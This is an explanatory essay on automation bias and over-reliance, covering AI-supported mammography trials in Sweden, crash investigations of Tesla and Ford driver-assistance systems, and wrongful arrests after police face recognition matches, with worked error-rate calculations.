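Reader studies can't show how often bad advice harms patients in practice. The best evidence on that comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's national screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for about 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Sweden.

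In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026, *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*).

| Outcome | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
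| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists had 44 percent fewer readings to do. The most relevant outcome for over-reliance is interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. If the AI missed a cancer and a radiologist reassured by it did too, that cancer would often turn up later as an interval cancer.

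Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and presents this as fewer missed cancers. Chance could explain the difference, because the trial's confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI if they could rule out a 20 percent increase, and they could.

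The higher sensitivity also needs some care. The researchers calculate it as

sensitivity = cancers found at screening / (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. AI helped find about 76 more cancers at screening but prevented only about 11 interval cancers. Most of the remaining extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have done harm, and finding those would be overdiagnosis. Sánchez notes that MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

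Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, found signs that radiologists relied too little on the AI. Radiologists discussed every mammogram that a radiologist or the AI had flagged and decided whether to recall the woman for more tests. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports that they recalled 14.2 percent of the women whom only one radiologist had flagged, and 3.4 percent of those recalled had cancer. They recalled 4.6 percent of the women whom only the AI had flagged, but 22 percent of those recalled had cancer.

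This comes to about five cancers from 142 recalls per 1,000 women flagged by the single radiologist, and ten cancers from 46 recalls per 1,000 flagged by the AI. The radiologists may have dismissed too many of the AI's flags. The researchers also offer a less worrying explanation, that the signs only the AI noticed were less obvious to people. Knowing how many of the women who were not recalled had cancer would help show which explanation is right.

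### How a team can gain while its readers stay open to bad advice

The results of MASAI and the reader studies are compatible, because they contain different proportions of AI mistakes. Let a be the share of cancers that the AI marks, g the increase in the share of these that radiologists find, and l the decrease in the share they find among cancers that the AI misses. The overall change is then

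change = a × g − (1 − a) × l

Suppose the AI's marks help radiologists find 10 percentage points more of the cancers it marks. For the loss on cancers it misses, take the 32 points from the study by Taib and colleagues. If the AI marks 90 percent of cancers, the change is

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 32 = 5.8 points

so the team finds more cancers, although its radiologists are just as easily misled as those in the study. If the AI marks only 70 percent, the change is

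0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 32 = −2.6 points

and the radiologists would do better without it. With these figures the benefit disappears when the AI marks fewer than about 76 percent of cancers. In the test by Taib and colleagues it had marked 65 percent, because the researchers had deliberately included many that it missed.

As a further protection in MASAI, two radiologists read the mammograms that the AI scored as highest risk. But mammograms with low scores had only one reader instead of two, so women whose cancers scored low could be worse off even though the programme as a whole found more cancers.

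By the same formula, a useful system would become harmful if a new scanner reduced the share of cancers that the AI marked from 90 to 70 percent and the radiologists went on trusting it as before. MASAI is therefore strong evidence that AI can improve screening under the conditions of the trial, but it doesn't test the combination that the 2020 warning was about.

### Other scanners, hospitals and patients

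Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024) that differences between scanners, scanning procedures and patient populations can bias a model. They advise hospitals to measure a model's accuracy on patients like their own before using it, and to watch for a decline afterwards. The paper offers guidance and does not measure how much accuracy a model loses on a new scanner.

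Evidence from other settings is more limited than the Swedish results might suggest. Conti and colleagues cite a review that found a significant gap in testing across ethnic groups, levels of cancer risk and types of scan. Another review found that most research had used film or ordinary digital mammograms. Clinics increasingly use tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers, and a model trained only on flat images may not work well on these scans.

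Results differ between places. On the Swedish mammograms used by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the AI alone flagged 69 percent of cancers, compared with 64 percent for the original radiologists, and both cleared 96 percent of healthy women. In a US study described by Imaging Technology News (2025), the AI flagged 74.4 percent of cancers and cleared 86.3 percent of healthy women, while radiologists flagged 88.6 percent and cleared 93.3 percent.

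The AI's higher sensitivity for US cancers doesn't mean that it worked better there, because the Swedish study counted cancers diagnosed up to two years after screening rather than one, which makes sensitivity look lower. The comparison with local radiologists is more informative. The AI did better than they did in Sweden and worse in the United States, so a hospital can't assume that a result from one country will hold in another. The patients, the radiologists and possibly the software also differed between the studies, so the comparison doesn't isolate how any one model's performance changes when it is used in a different country.

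The results also depended on the threshold. When the US researchers counted intermediate scores as positive too, the AI flagged 94 percent of cancers but would have recalled 41.8 percent of all women.

None of the reader studies moved an AI to a new hospital and observed whether its users noticed a decline in its performance. The closest is the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, which gave clinicians advice from models that relied on age. Such a model might do well in a hospital where most of the older patients with breathing failure have pneumonia, and badly in one where they don't. Clinicians were less accurate with the models' advice than they had been alone, even when a heatmap showed the problem.

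Sánchez gives an example from outside imaging. Hospitals were already using a model to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, when outside researchers tested it and found a problem that routine use had not revealed. Given one patient who would develop sepsis and one who would not, the model ranked them correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### Reading the image before seeing the AI's opinion

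Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends that radiologists form their own reading before they open the AI's output. He calls this "the cheapest available protection" against anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who sees the AI's all-clear first may never look for a suspicious shadow, but if she has noted the shadow beforehand, she has to reject her own finding to accept the all-clear.

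The MASAI radiologists read each mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. The good results show that this method is practical in a large programme. But the trial had no group that saw the marks immediately, so it can't show how much the order contributed to the results. Withholding the marks also may not completely hide the AI's assessment, because a radiologist who knows that a mammogram is due for double reading also knows that its risk score is high.

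Pesapane's experiment showed radiologists the AI's ratings either before or after their own reading. They followed 36.1 percent of the altered ratings when they saw them first. When they did their own reading first, they changed a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9 percent of cases. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first can include mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway, while the second counts only changes of mind. Even so, an independent first reading clearly did not fully protect them from bad advice.

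If radiologists also write down their first readings, the hospital can check them once biopsies and later scans show who had cancer. It can then count how often radiologists changed a right answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and how often they did the reverse. If changes from right to wrong become more common after a new scanner arrives, the AI may no longer suit the images. From the final decisions alone, the hospital could not tell the AI's influence from the radiologists' own mistakes. Pesapane suggests a one-line note for every disagreement, which would be less work but would leave out cases where the radiologist and the AI were both wrong.

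Radiologists in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 13 seconds per mammogram instead of 21 when the AI's output was visible from the start. A careful first reading without it would give up some of that saving. MASAI mostly avoided this trade-off because its main saving came from using one radiologist instead of two for most women.

Regularly reading mammograms without AI might also keep radiologists' skills from fading, a problem that Bainbridge described in 1983. Sánchez reports a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel by camera. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent before they began using AI routinely to 22.4 percent afterward. The study had no control group, so other changes may have caused some of the decline.

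## Drivers supervising Tesla and Ford driver assistance

A driver whose car is steering itself may have only a few seconds to notice and correct a mistake, perhaps after months with nothing to correct, whereas a radiologist can usually look at a mammogram again.

A partial automation system steers a car and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and stays ready to take over. The standards body SAE International classes this as Level 2 on its scale of driving automation. By definition, a Level 2 system is expected to fail to recognise some events. The driver's main job is therefore to monitor the system, as NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) explains. Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised) are Level 2 systems, as is Ford's BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways.

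Two US agencies investigate these systems. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety and looks for defects that warrant a recall. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual crashes and can only make recommendations.

When a car on partial automation runs into a stopped vehicle, the crash often involves both a perception failure, in which the car's sensors and software miss or misjudge the hazard, and a supervision failure, in which the driver has time to deal with the hazard but doesn't.

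### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) closed an investigation into whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. It covered 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. Investigators set aside 489 of them because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise irrelevant. They sorted the other 467 into three groups:

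- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle, although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe
- 145 in which the car left the road where there was little grip, such as on a wet surface
- 111 in which the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident

At least 13 fatal crashes involved apparent misuse that Tesla could have foreseen. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot gave drivers more confidence than comparable systems did because it took more control and was easy to switch on, while its checks on their attention were weak.

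The first group fits the 2020 warning best, since neither the car nor the driver responded in time. In the third group, the car may have detected the road correctly while the driver wrongly believed it was still steering. The counts leave out crashes that drivers prevented by taking over, so they can't show what share of Autopilot's mistakes drivers miss.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars for a software update meant to improve the warnings and make it clearer when Autopilot was on. Quartz reported that Tesla issued the recall while disagreeing with NHTSA, and that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse that part.

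When NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened a new one to check whether the recall had worked. Bloomberg Tax's *Tesla Autopilot Probed by US After 20 Crashes in Four Months* (2024) reports that one reason was 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Those crashes alone don't show that the recall failed, because the cars might have crashed more often without it. Fortune (2024) reports a more telling result, that investigators could find no difference between the warnings before and after the update. They asked Tesla how it had used human behaviour to test the fix.

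### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian (Fortune, 2024). The system relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from its cars in 2021 and added software that is supposed to detect poor visibility and warn the driver.

By March 2026, the investigation had grown to cover nine crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes crashes in which the software did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar conditions. In each, the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

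Tesla started work on an update to the warning software on June 28, 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting the crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. Tesla has said that a newer way of processing camera data eliminates the glare problem, but NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released it or which cars had it. The agency also suspects that Tesla underreported these crashes because of gaps in its data.

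On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that the investigation covers about 3.2 million cars and that an engineering analysis typically comes before a recall.

ImageNet-C includes artificial fog, but a good score on it would not show that a system can detect when real fog has made its perception unreliable. In these crashes, the system missed the vehicle ahead and also did not detect in time that its visibility was poor. NHTSA's summary has no information on whether the drivers were watching the road or could see any better than the cameras, so it is unclear how far supervision failed too.

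Other crashes are even harder to classify. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted from the public reports why they had stopped. *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* (Campbell, 2026) describes another fatal crash, in which the driver had overridden the system and so was hardly following it blindly.

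### Thirty seconds in San Antonio

A crash in San Antonio, Texas, on February 24, 2024, is much better documented. At 9:48 p.m. a Ford Mustang Mach-E was travelling at about 75 mph in the centre lane of a highway, with BlueCruise on in hands-free mode. The night was clear, traffic was light, and the road was straight, dry and lit. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, probably with some of its lights on. Its driver had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, but investigators could not establish why he had stopped.

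The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The table lists the alerts and the log of his gaze from the NTSB report, along with distances calculated from the car's final speed.

| Seconds before impact | Feet from the Honda | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 3,200 | Alert: the driver has looked away for at least 5 seconds |
| 12 | 1,300 | The Honda comes into clear view |
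| 8 | 880 | Second alert, for the same reason |
| 5.0 to 3.6 | 550 to 390 | He looks at the screen |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | 390 to 350 | He looks at the road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | 350 to 175 | He looks at the screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | 175 to 130 | He looks at the road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | 130 to 20 | He looks at the screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | 20 to 0 | He looks at the road |

Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away, and the Honda's driver died. The Ford's driver told police he had seen "a black thing" and little else.

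The driver had enough time to stop. If he had taken two seconds to react and then braked as hard as a car like this can on a dry road, he would have needed about 430 feet to stop from 75 mph, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet. The second alert came at twice the stopping distance. Even if he had recognised the danger only at the start of the first glance in the log, 3.6 seconds before impact, he would have hit the Honda at only about 30 mph. In a study cited by the NTSB, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision was about 76 percent at 74 mph and below 1 percent at 39 mph.

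Another driver, who was steering and controlling her speed herself, had changed lanes to avoid the same Honda 5 to 15 seconds earlier. She did so even though it can be hard to tell at night that a car far ahead is stationary, and drivers don't expect a stopped car on an empty highway.

The Ford failed to brake partly because of a design choice. Above 65 mph, its cruise control does not slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this because signs and bridges can look like stopped vehicles, and braking hard for a bridge is also dangerous. The owner's manual does not mention the limit. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system without that limit, but it activates only when camera and radar data together give it high confidence. Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle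 at night at highway speed.

The module that should have stored the sensor data and the forward camera's images recorded nothing about the crash, so no one can say whether the software failed to detect the Honda or detected it and discarded the detection.

The NTSB blamed the crash mainly on the driver's distraction, which it attributed to over-reliance on BlueCruise, and named the system's failure to respond as a contributing factor. The distraction is well documented, but its cause is less certain because people also look at navigation screens in cars without automation, and investigators never got to interview him. They inferred over-reliance from his long glances away from the road, the earlier alerts, and signs that he understood the system's limits.

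### The Philadelphia crash and the speed of the tests

Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stopped cars in Philadelphia and killed both drivers of those cars. This time the sensor record survived. Two seconds before impact, the car was tracking a moving vehicle, probably one that had just swerved around the stopped cars. It then registered nothing ahead until 0.4 seconds before impact, when it detected a stationary vehicle with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. The software requested a collision warning only in the last 0.2 seconds.

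The perception failure is clear, but over-reliance is only one of several explanations for the driver's failure. She might have crashed even without driver assistance, because she was doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone, was probably holding a phone in front of her, and had a blood alcohol level that the NTSB estimates at around twice the legal limit.

The Mach-E had done well in official tests of automatic emergency braking, but the tests with a stopped car ahead only went up to 25 mph in the US and about 50 mph in Europe. Both Fords crashed at more than 70 mph. A buyer who saw the good ratings would have learned nothing about braking at the speed at which people use the system, which is a simple example of the first claim in the 2020 warning. A new US standard, which most new vehicles must meet from September 2029, requires cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 mph. From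 62 to 90 mph, they only have to start braking.

The problem may extend beyond large carmakers. In September 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, after five crashes into stopped vehicles killed three people (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*).

### What drivers do after a month

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, lent people cars for a month to find out whether drivers become less attentive as they get used to a system. Crash files can't show this, because nobody recorded how the people involved drove at first.

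In IIHS's first study with Volvo's Pilot Assist, drivers became more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement over the month. By the end, they were also over 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually, according to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*. Laboratory studies of complacency would predict this change, which here happened on real roads.

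IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a larger analysis of three groups of Volvo drivers. Some drivers grew more distracted over time, while others were more distracted with the system from the start. One group was about as likely to do other things in the second fortnight as in the first, and was distracted for more than 30 percent of the time throughout. Some people therefore seem to decide almost immediately that they can look away, without first seeing months of flawless driving.

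These comparisons follow people as they gain experience with a system, but the 2020 warning was about the system improving. The NTSB report cites 2025 research in which later versions of one carmaker's system steered for longer without interruption, and their drivers did other things at the wheel considerably more. This is close to the evidence needed to support the warning. But the research appears to be the same three-group Volvo study, published as *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025). Its lead author, Ian Reagan, said in the IIHS release that the researchers couldn't be sure the differences came from the software, because the groups were made up of different people and some may have been more easily distracted.

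Some evidence suggests that drivers stay more engaged when the steering is less precise. Systems that let the driver steer alongside the software keep the car less exactly in the middle of its lane. The NTSB cites research in which this improved drivers' engagement, apparently because they could feel that the steering was imperfect. In a survey of 1,260 owners, those whose cars actually share the steering were 40 to 48 percent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous (IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*). The survey measured intentions, and owners of different brands may differ in other ways.

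None of this research measured how many of the system's mistakes drivers missed. The NTSB notes that drivers also tend to look away more when a situation seems less risky. That may usually be harmless on an empty straight road, but the San Antonio driver was on such a road.

### Watching the driver

Older systems estimate attention from slight turns of the steering wheel, which is a poor measure. During a fatal trip in Florida in 2016, a Tesla driver had Autopilot on for 37 minutes, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

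In another IIHS study, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. Many quickly learned the timing of the attention reminders. Drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, which mostly kept the warnings from escalating (Malay Mail, 2024). The reminders changed what drivers did with their hands, but a nudge is weak evidence that they were watching the road.

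Cameras pointed at the driver's face are better because they measure where the driver is looking. BlueCruise alerts the driver after five seconds of looking away, then gives increasingly urgent alerts, and finally brakes. But in the cars that crashed, a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. This is why the San Antonio driver got no alert in the last five seconds before the crash, although he spent four of them looking at the screen. The software classed him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

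In Philadelphia, the camera recorded the driver as looking at the windshield throughout the last five seconds before the crash. Investigators put someone in a similar car with a phone at the top of the steering wheel, and the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road.

The European testing programme Euro NCAP sets stricter conditions for its top safety ratings. A car must warn drivers when they look away for three seconds, or when shorter glances away add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only after they look at the road for two full seconds. Under the three-second rule, the second alert in San Antonio would have come at least two seconds earlier. That might have helped, but an alert can make drivers look up without making them take in what is ahead. The actual alert came early enough for the driver to stop, and he went back to the screen.

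The European Union has required distraction warnings in all new cars since July 2026. The NTSB wants NHTSA to require driver monitoring in all new US cars with partial automation. In September 2026, a member of Congress urged NHTSA to act on the misuse of Tesla's systems, including by drivers who fell asleep (Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers*, 2026).

### Restricting a system to approved roads

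Another safeguard is to block a system wherever its maker hasn't prepared it to work. Ford allows hands-free driving only on highways that it has mapped in detail and that have no crossings, and the car enforces this limit. The NTSB approves of this approach and contrasts it with the Teslas it investigated earlier, which relied on drivers to follow the instructions.

Both BlueCruise crashes happened on approved roads. A map can show which roads have wide lanes and gentle curves, but not whether someone has broken down in one of the lanes. It can also be out of date, and the Ford's map listed the speed limit in the Philadelphia work zone as 55 mph instead of 45.

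A speed restriction would match the known weakness more closely. Hands-free BlueCruise works up to 80 mph, and the mode that requires hands on the wheel works up to 113 mph on most roads with suitable lane markings. The NTSB recommends guidelines that tie the maximum speed to what the whole system can do, including its emergency braking. Such a restriction would make the cars slower and less convenient, so carmakers have a reason to resist it.

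Ford is instead extending BlueCruise. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that the next generation will handle merges and interchanges, still under the driver's supervision. Drivers will have to watch for more kinds of mistakes while doing less of the driving themselves.

### Are these cars safer?

Partial automation could still save lives if it prevents more crashes than inattention causes. Tesla says it does, reporting one crash for every 7.08 million miles with Autopilot on in the third quarter of 2024, and one for every 1.29 million miles in Teslas not using it.

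The obvious objection is that people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile anyway. An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose cars crash once every 5 million miles on highways and once every million miles in towns, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 95 percent of Autopilot miles but only 30 percent of other miles are on highways, the crash rates per million miles are

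Autopilot: 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24

No Autopilot: 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.70 × 1 = 0.76

Autopilot then appears three times as safe, although it makes no difference on either kind of road. Drivers may also switch it off in bad weather or heavy traffic, which puts the most dangerous miles in the group driven without Autopilot. A comparison with all US cars adds other differences, such as the ages of the cars and their drivers.

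The NTSB describes a fairer comparison by IIHS, which compared Nissans and BMWs that had partial automation with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for factors such as headlights and visibility, IIHS found that partial automation did not lower crash rates. This is evidence against a large benefit, but also against the idea that inattention has made these cars much more dangerous. The cars were from 2013 to 2019, so the result is weak evidence about the latest systems.

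Raw crash counts can make Tesla look worse than it is. Carmakers have to report serious crashes involving partial automation to NHTSA, and by the end of 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85 percent of the total. Ford had filed 35. But Tesla's cars usually report crashes to the company automatically, whereas Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from an online forum. Ford announced in 2026 that drivers had covered a billion hands-free miles (Dnistran, in *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*), but no one can judge how safe those miles were without a complete count of crashes.

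### Cars without a supervisor

According to Newsday, nobody in the United States can buy a fully autonomous car. But companies such as Waymo run driverless taxis, whose passengers have no duty to watch the road. Removing the driver eliminates the problem of driver inattention, but also the chance that an attentive driver will catch a mistake.

Suppose a supervised car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver misses one in 100. One mistake then goes uncaught every million miles. To be equally safe, a driverless car can make only one such mistake per million miles, so its software must be 100 times as reliable as the supervised car's. If the driver relaxes and misses one mistake in 20, one goes uncaught every 200,000 miles, and the driverless car's software needs to be only 20 times as reliable.

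Remote staff can help a driverless car, but usually only if its software detects that it needs help. NHTSA's investigation suggests that Full Self-Driving often can't detect this in glare and fog.

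## Police face recognition and the European law on over-reliance

Police officers usually have plenty of time to check a face recognition match before arresting anyone. They can ask where the person was that day, look for more footage or talk to witnesses. Even so, several US police forces have arrested innocent people after false matches. The European Union has passed a law that mentions automation bias by name and will require makers of such systems to address it.

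### How a face search works

Border gates use face recognition to check a traveller against one passport photo, whereas a police search compares one picture with everyone in a database. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), a talk by a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains the steps of a police search. An officer submits a picture of the unknown person, often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that should be similar for any two photographs of the same person. It then compares this vector with the stored vector of every face in the database.

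Each comparison produces a similarity score. According to Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, this is usually the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, u and v:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, and it falls as the angle between them grows.

The software can return a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight highest-scoring faces, or only those that score above a threshold. Police investigations typically use a fixed list, and an officer judges whether any of the faces matches. If the culprit isn't in the database, the officer still gets eight faces, all of them wrong. Grother puts the software's false alarm rate in that case at 100 percent, so the officer is the only protection against a mistake.

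A threshold helps only if officers don't lower it. In Grother's example of a search with Clearview AI's software, a threshold of 45 returns nobody, but the officer can then lower it to 42 and get two leads.

### Accuracy on mugshots and on worse pictures

NIST tests search software from companies around the world and reports two main error rates. The miss rate is how often a search for someone in the database fails to return that person. The false positive rate is how often a search for someone who is not in the database returns somebody.

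*FRVT 1:N Identification*, an undated summary of NIST's results by the competing vendor Neurotechnology, reports that the best algorithm missed 0.12 percent of people in a test on 12 million mugshots, with the false positive rate set at 0.3 percent. Results on some harder pictures are also improving. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), another vendor, says its newest software made over 40 percent fewer errors than its 2025 entry when matching border photographs with visa photographs.

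A test Grother ran with photographs of himself suggests how robust the software has become. He added a 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people and searched for it with other pictures of himself, using ten algorithms. Pictures with his face in shadow or turned 90 degrees from the camera returned the portrait as the top match, with a high score. The test covered only one man's face, and a few pictures still failed, but older software would probably have missed many more.

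Error rates on mugshots are a poor guide to accuracy on security footage. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) attributed its low error rates to mostly excellent pictures of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present. A ceiling camera films a shoplifter without that cooperation. NIST also tests webcam, profile and kiosk pictures, and now runs a separate benchmark for people in video. But a buyer who sees only the headline mugshot figure learns little about how accurate a system will be on a blurred still.

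Grother says that face search works within a "capture envelope", a range of acceptable pose, light, sharpness and resolution. Outside it, the software can miss people or give a high score to the wrong person. Even a face only 32 by 24 pixels can get a high score against a stranger. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) reports an experiment in which blur and low resolution significantly increased false positives. These faults are common in surveillance pictures, as *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) points out, and they also make the comparison harder for the officer.

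### Why a large database produces lookalikes

Let f be the chance that the software wrongly matches two different people in a single comparison, and N the number of people in the database. If the culprit isn't in it and the comparisons are independent, then

expected false matches = N × f

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

Take a false-match rate of one in a million, which Grother notes is what Apple claims for unlocking a phone with Face ID. With 12 million people in the database, the search should produce

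12,000,000 × 0.000001 = 12 false matches

and the chance of at least one is over 99.99 percent. To keep the false positive rate at 0.3 percent, as in the mugshot test, the software can wrongly match only about one pair in four billion.

The number of wrong matches also depends on how often the culprit is in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and the culprit is in the database for half of them. With the mugshot error rates, they get about 499 right matches and one or two wrong ones. If poor footage raises both error rates to 20 percent, they get 400 right matches and 100 wrong ones, so one match in five points to an innocent person. If the software returns eight faces every time, the 500 searches for culprits who are not in the database alone produce 4,000 wrong candidates.

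An average rate can also hide large differences between groups. At the same threshold, one algorithm in Grother's talk had a false positive rate of about 1 in 16 for East Asian women and 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men.

### An arrest in Kentucky

ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) describes the case of Alain Vizcay Osorio. Someone had presented an allegedly fraudulent check at a bank, and a face search pointed to Osorio. Police arrested and jailed him in 2024. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the check was presented.

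Osorio then sued the Florence, Kentucky, police detective for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that the detective had no automatic immunity at this stage.

There was therefore evidence of where Osorio had been, but it became decisive only after his arrest. In his complaint, Osorio accuses the detective of relying on the match alone and failing to verify his identity properly. He also says that the department's own policy allowed officers to use face recognition only as a source of leads. No court has yet decided whether the accusations are true. If they are, a written rule already in place did not prevent over-reliance. The case can't show why the detective stopped checking, which could have been trust in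 the software, lack of time or carelessness.

Even when police look for more evidence, a face search can make that evidence less reliable. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the "suspect" in a photo lineup was an innocent person whom face recognition had picked from a database of 500, 5,000 or 24,000 pictures. The larger the database, the more likely witnesses were to choose the wrong person, and the more confident they were in that choice.

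A larger database is more likely to contain a close lookalike, who can fool the witness as well as the software. The witness then seems to confirm the match independently, although both errors come from the same resemblance. Slides published by Courthouse Libraries BC describe a real case in which the software wrongly matched a man and an eyewitness then identified him from a set of photographs.

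### How many wrongful arrests are known

The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. One of those arrested, Christopher Gatlin, spent 17 months in jail for an assault he didn't commit. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at over a dozen in recent years. The two counts may have used different criteria, and "at least nine" is consistent with over a dozen.

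More cases came to light later in the year. In September, a Tennessee woman who had spent six months in jail sued over a false match. According to her complaint, North Dakota police had treated the match as grounds for arrest without any supporting evidence (McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*). McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, reports similar arrests in Jacksonville. Some of these cases may already be in the CBS count, so adding them could count them twice.

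All these figures are minimums, because a suspect may never learn that police used face recognition. Nobody can calculate an error rate from them either, because there is no full count of searches or of the arrests that followed. The known cases also do not show that better software has made officers less careful, since that would require knowing how often officers accepted wrong matches before and after an improvement.

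### How a verdict changes what people see

In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. Some judged 12 difficult pairs without help. The others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people" and were told the label came from a computer or from another human. Each pair had one label for half of these volunteers and the opposite label for the rest, so any difference between the two halves' answers came from the label, not the faces.

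| Label | Different people judged the same (%) | Same person judged the same (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 70 |
| "Same person" | 25 | 72 |
| "Different people" | 17 | 66 |

The label could have made people look less carefully, or it could have changed how much resemblance they required. Signal detection theory separates these. Let H be the share of same-person pairs that people call the same, F the share of different-person pairs that they call the same, and z the function that converts a share into a position on the normal curve. Then

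sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity measures how well people distinguish matching pairs of faces from non-matching ones, and a lower criterion means they need less resemblance to say "same". Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion was clearly lower with the "same" label, at 0.05 compared with 0.27 for "different". The volunteers apparently examined the faces about equally well with either label but accepted a weaker resemblance when the label was "same". This is automation bias in the decision, without the reduced attention found in complacency.

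Labels attributed to a human had almost exactly the same effect, although more volunteers said they distrusted other people's judgments than said they distrusted a computer's. So part of the problem is a general tendency to follow an earlier judgment, which would remain if police replaced the software with a colleague.

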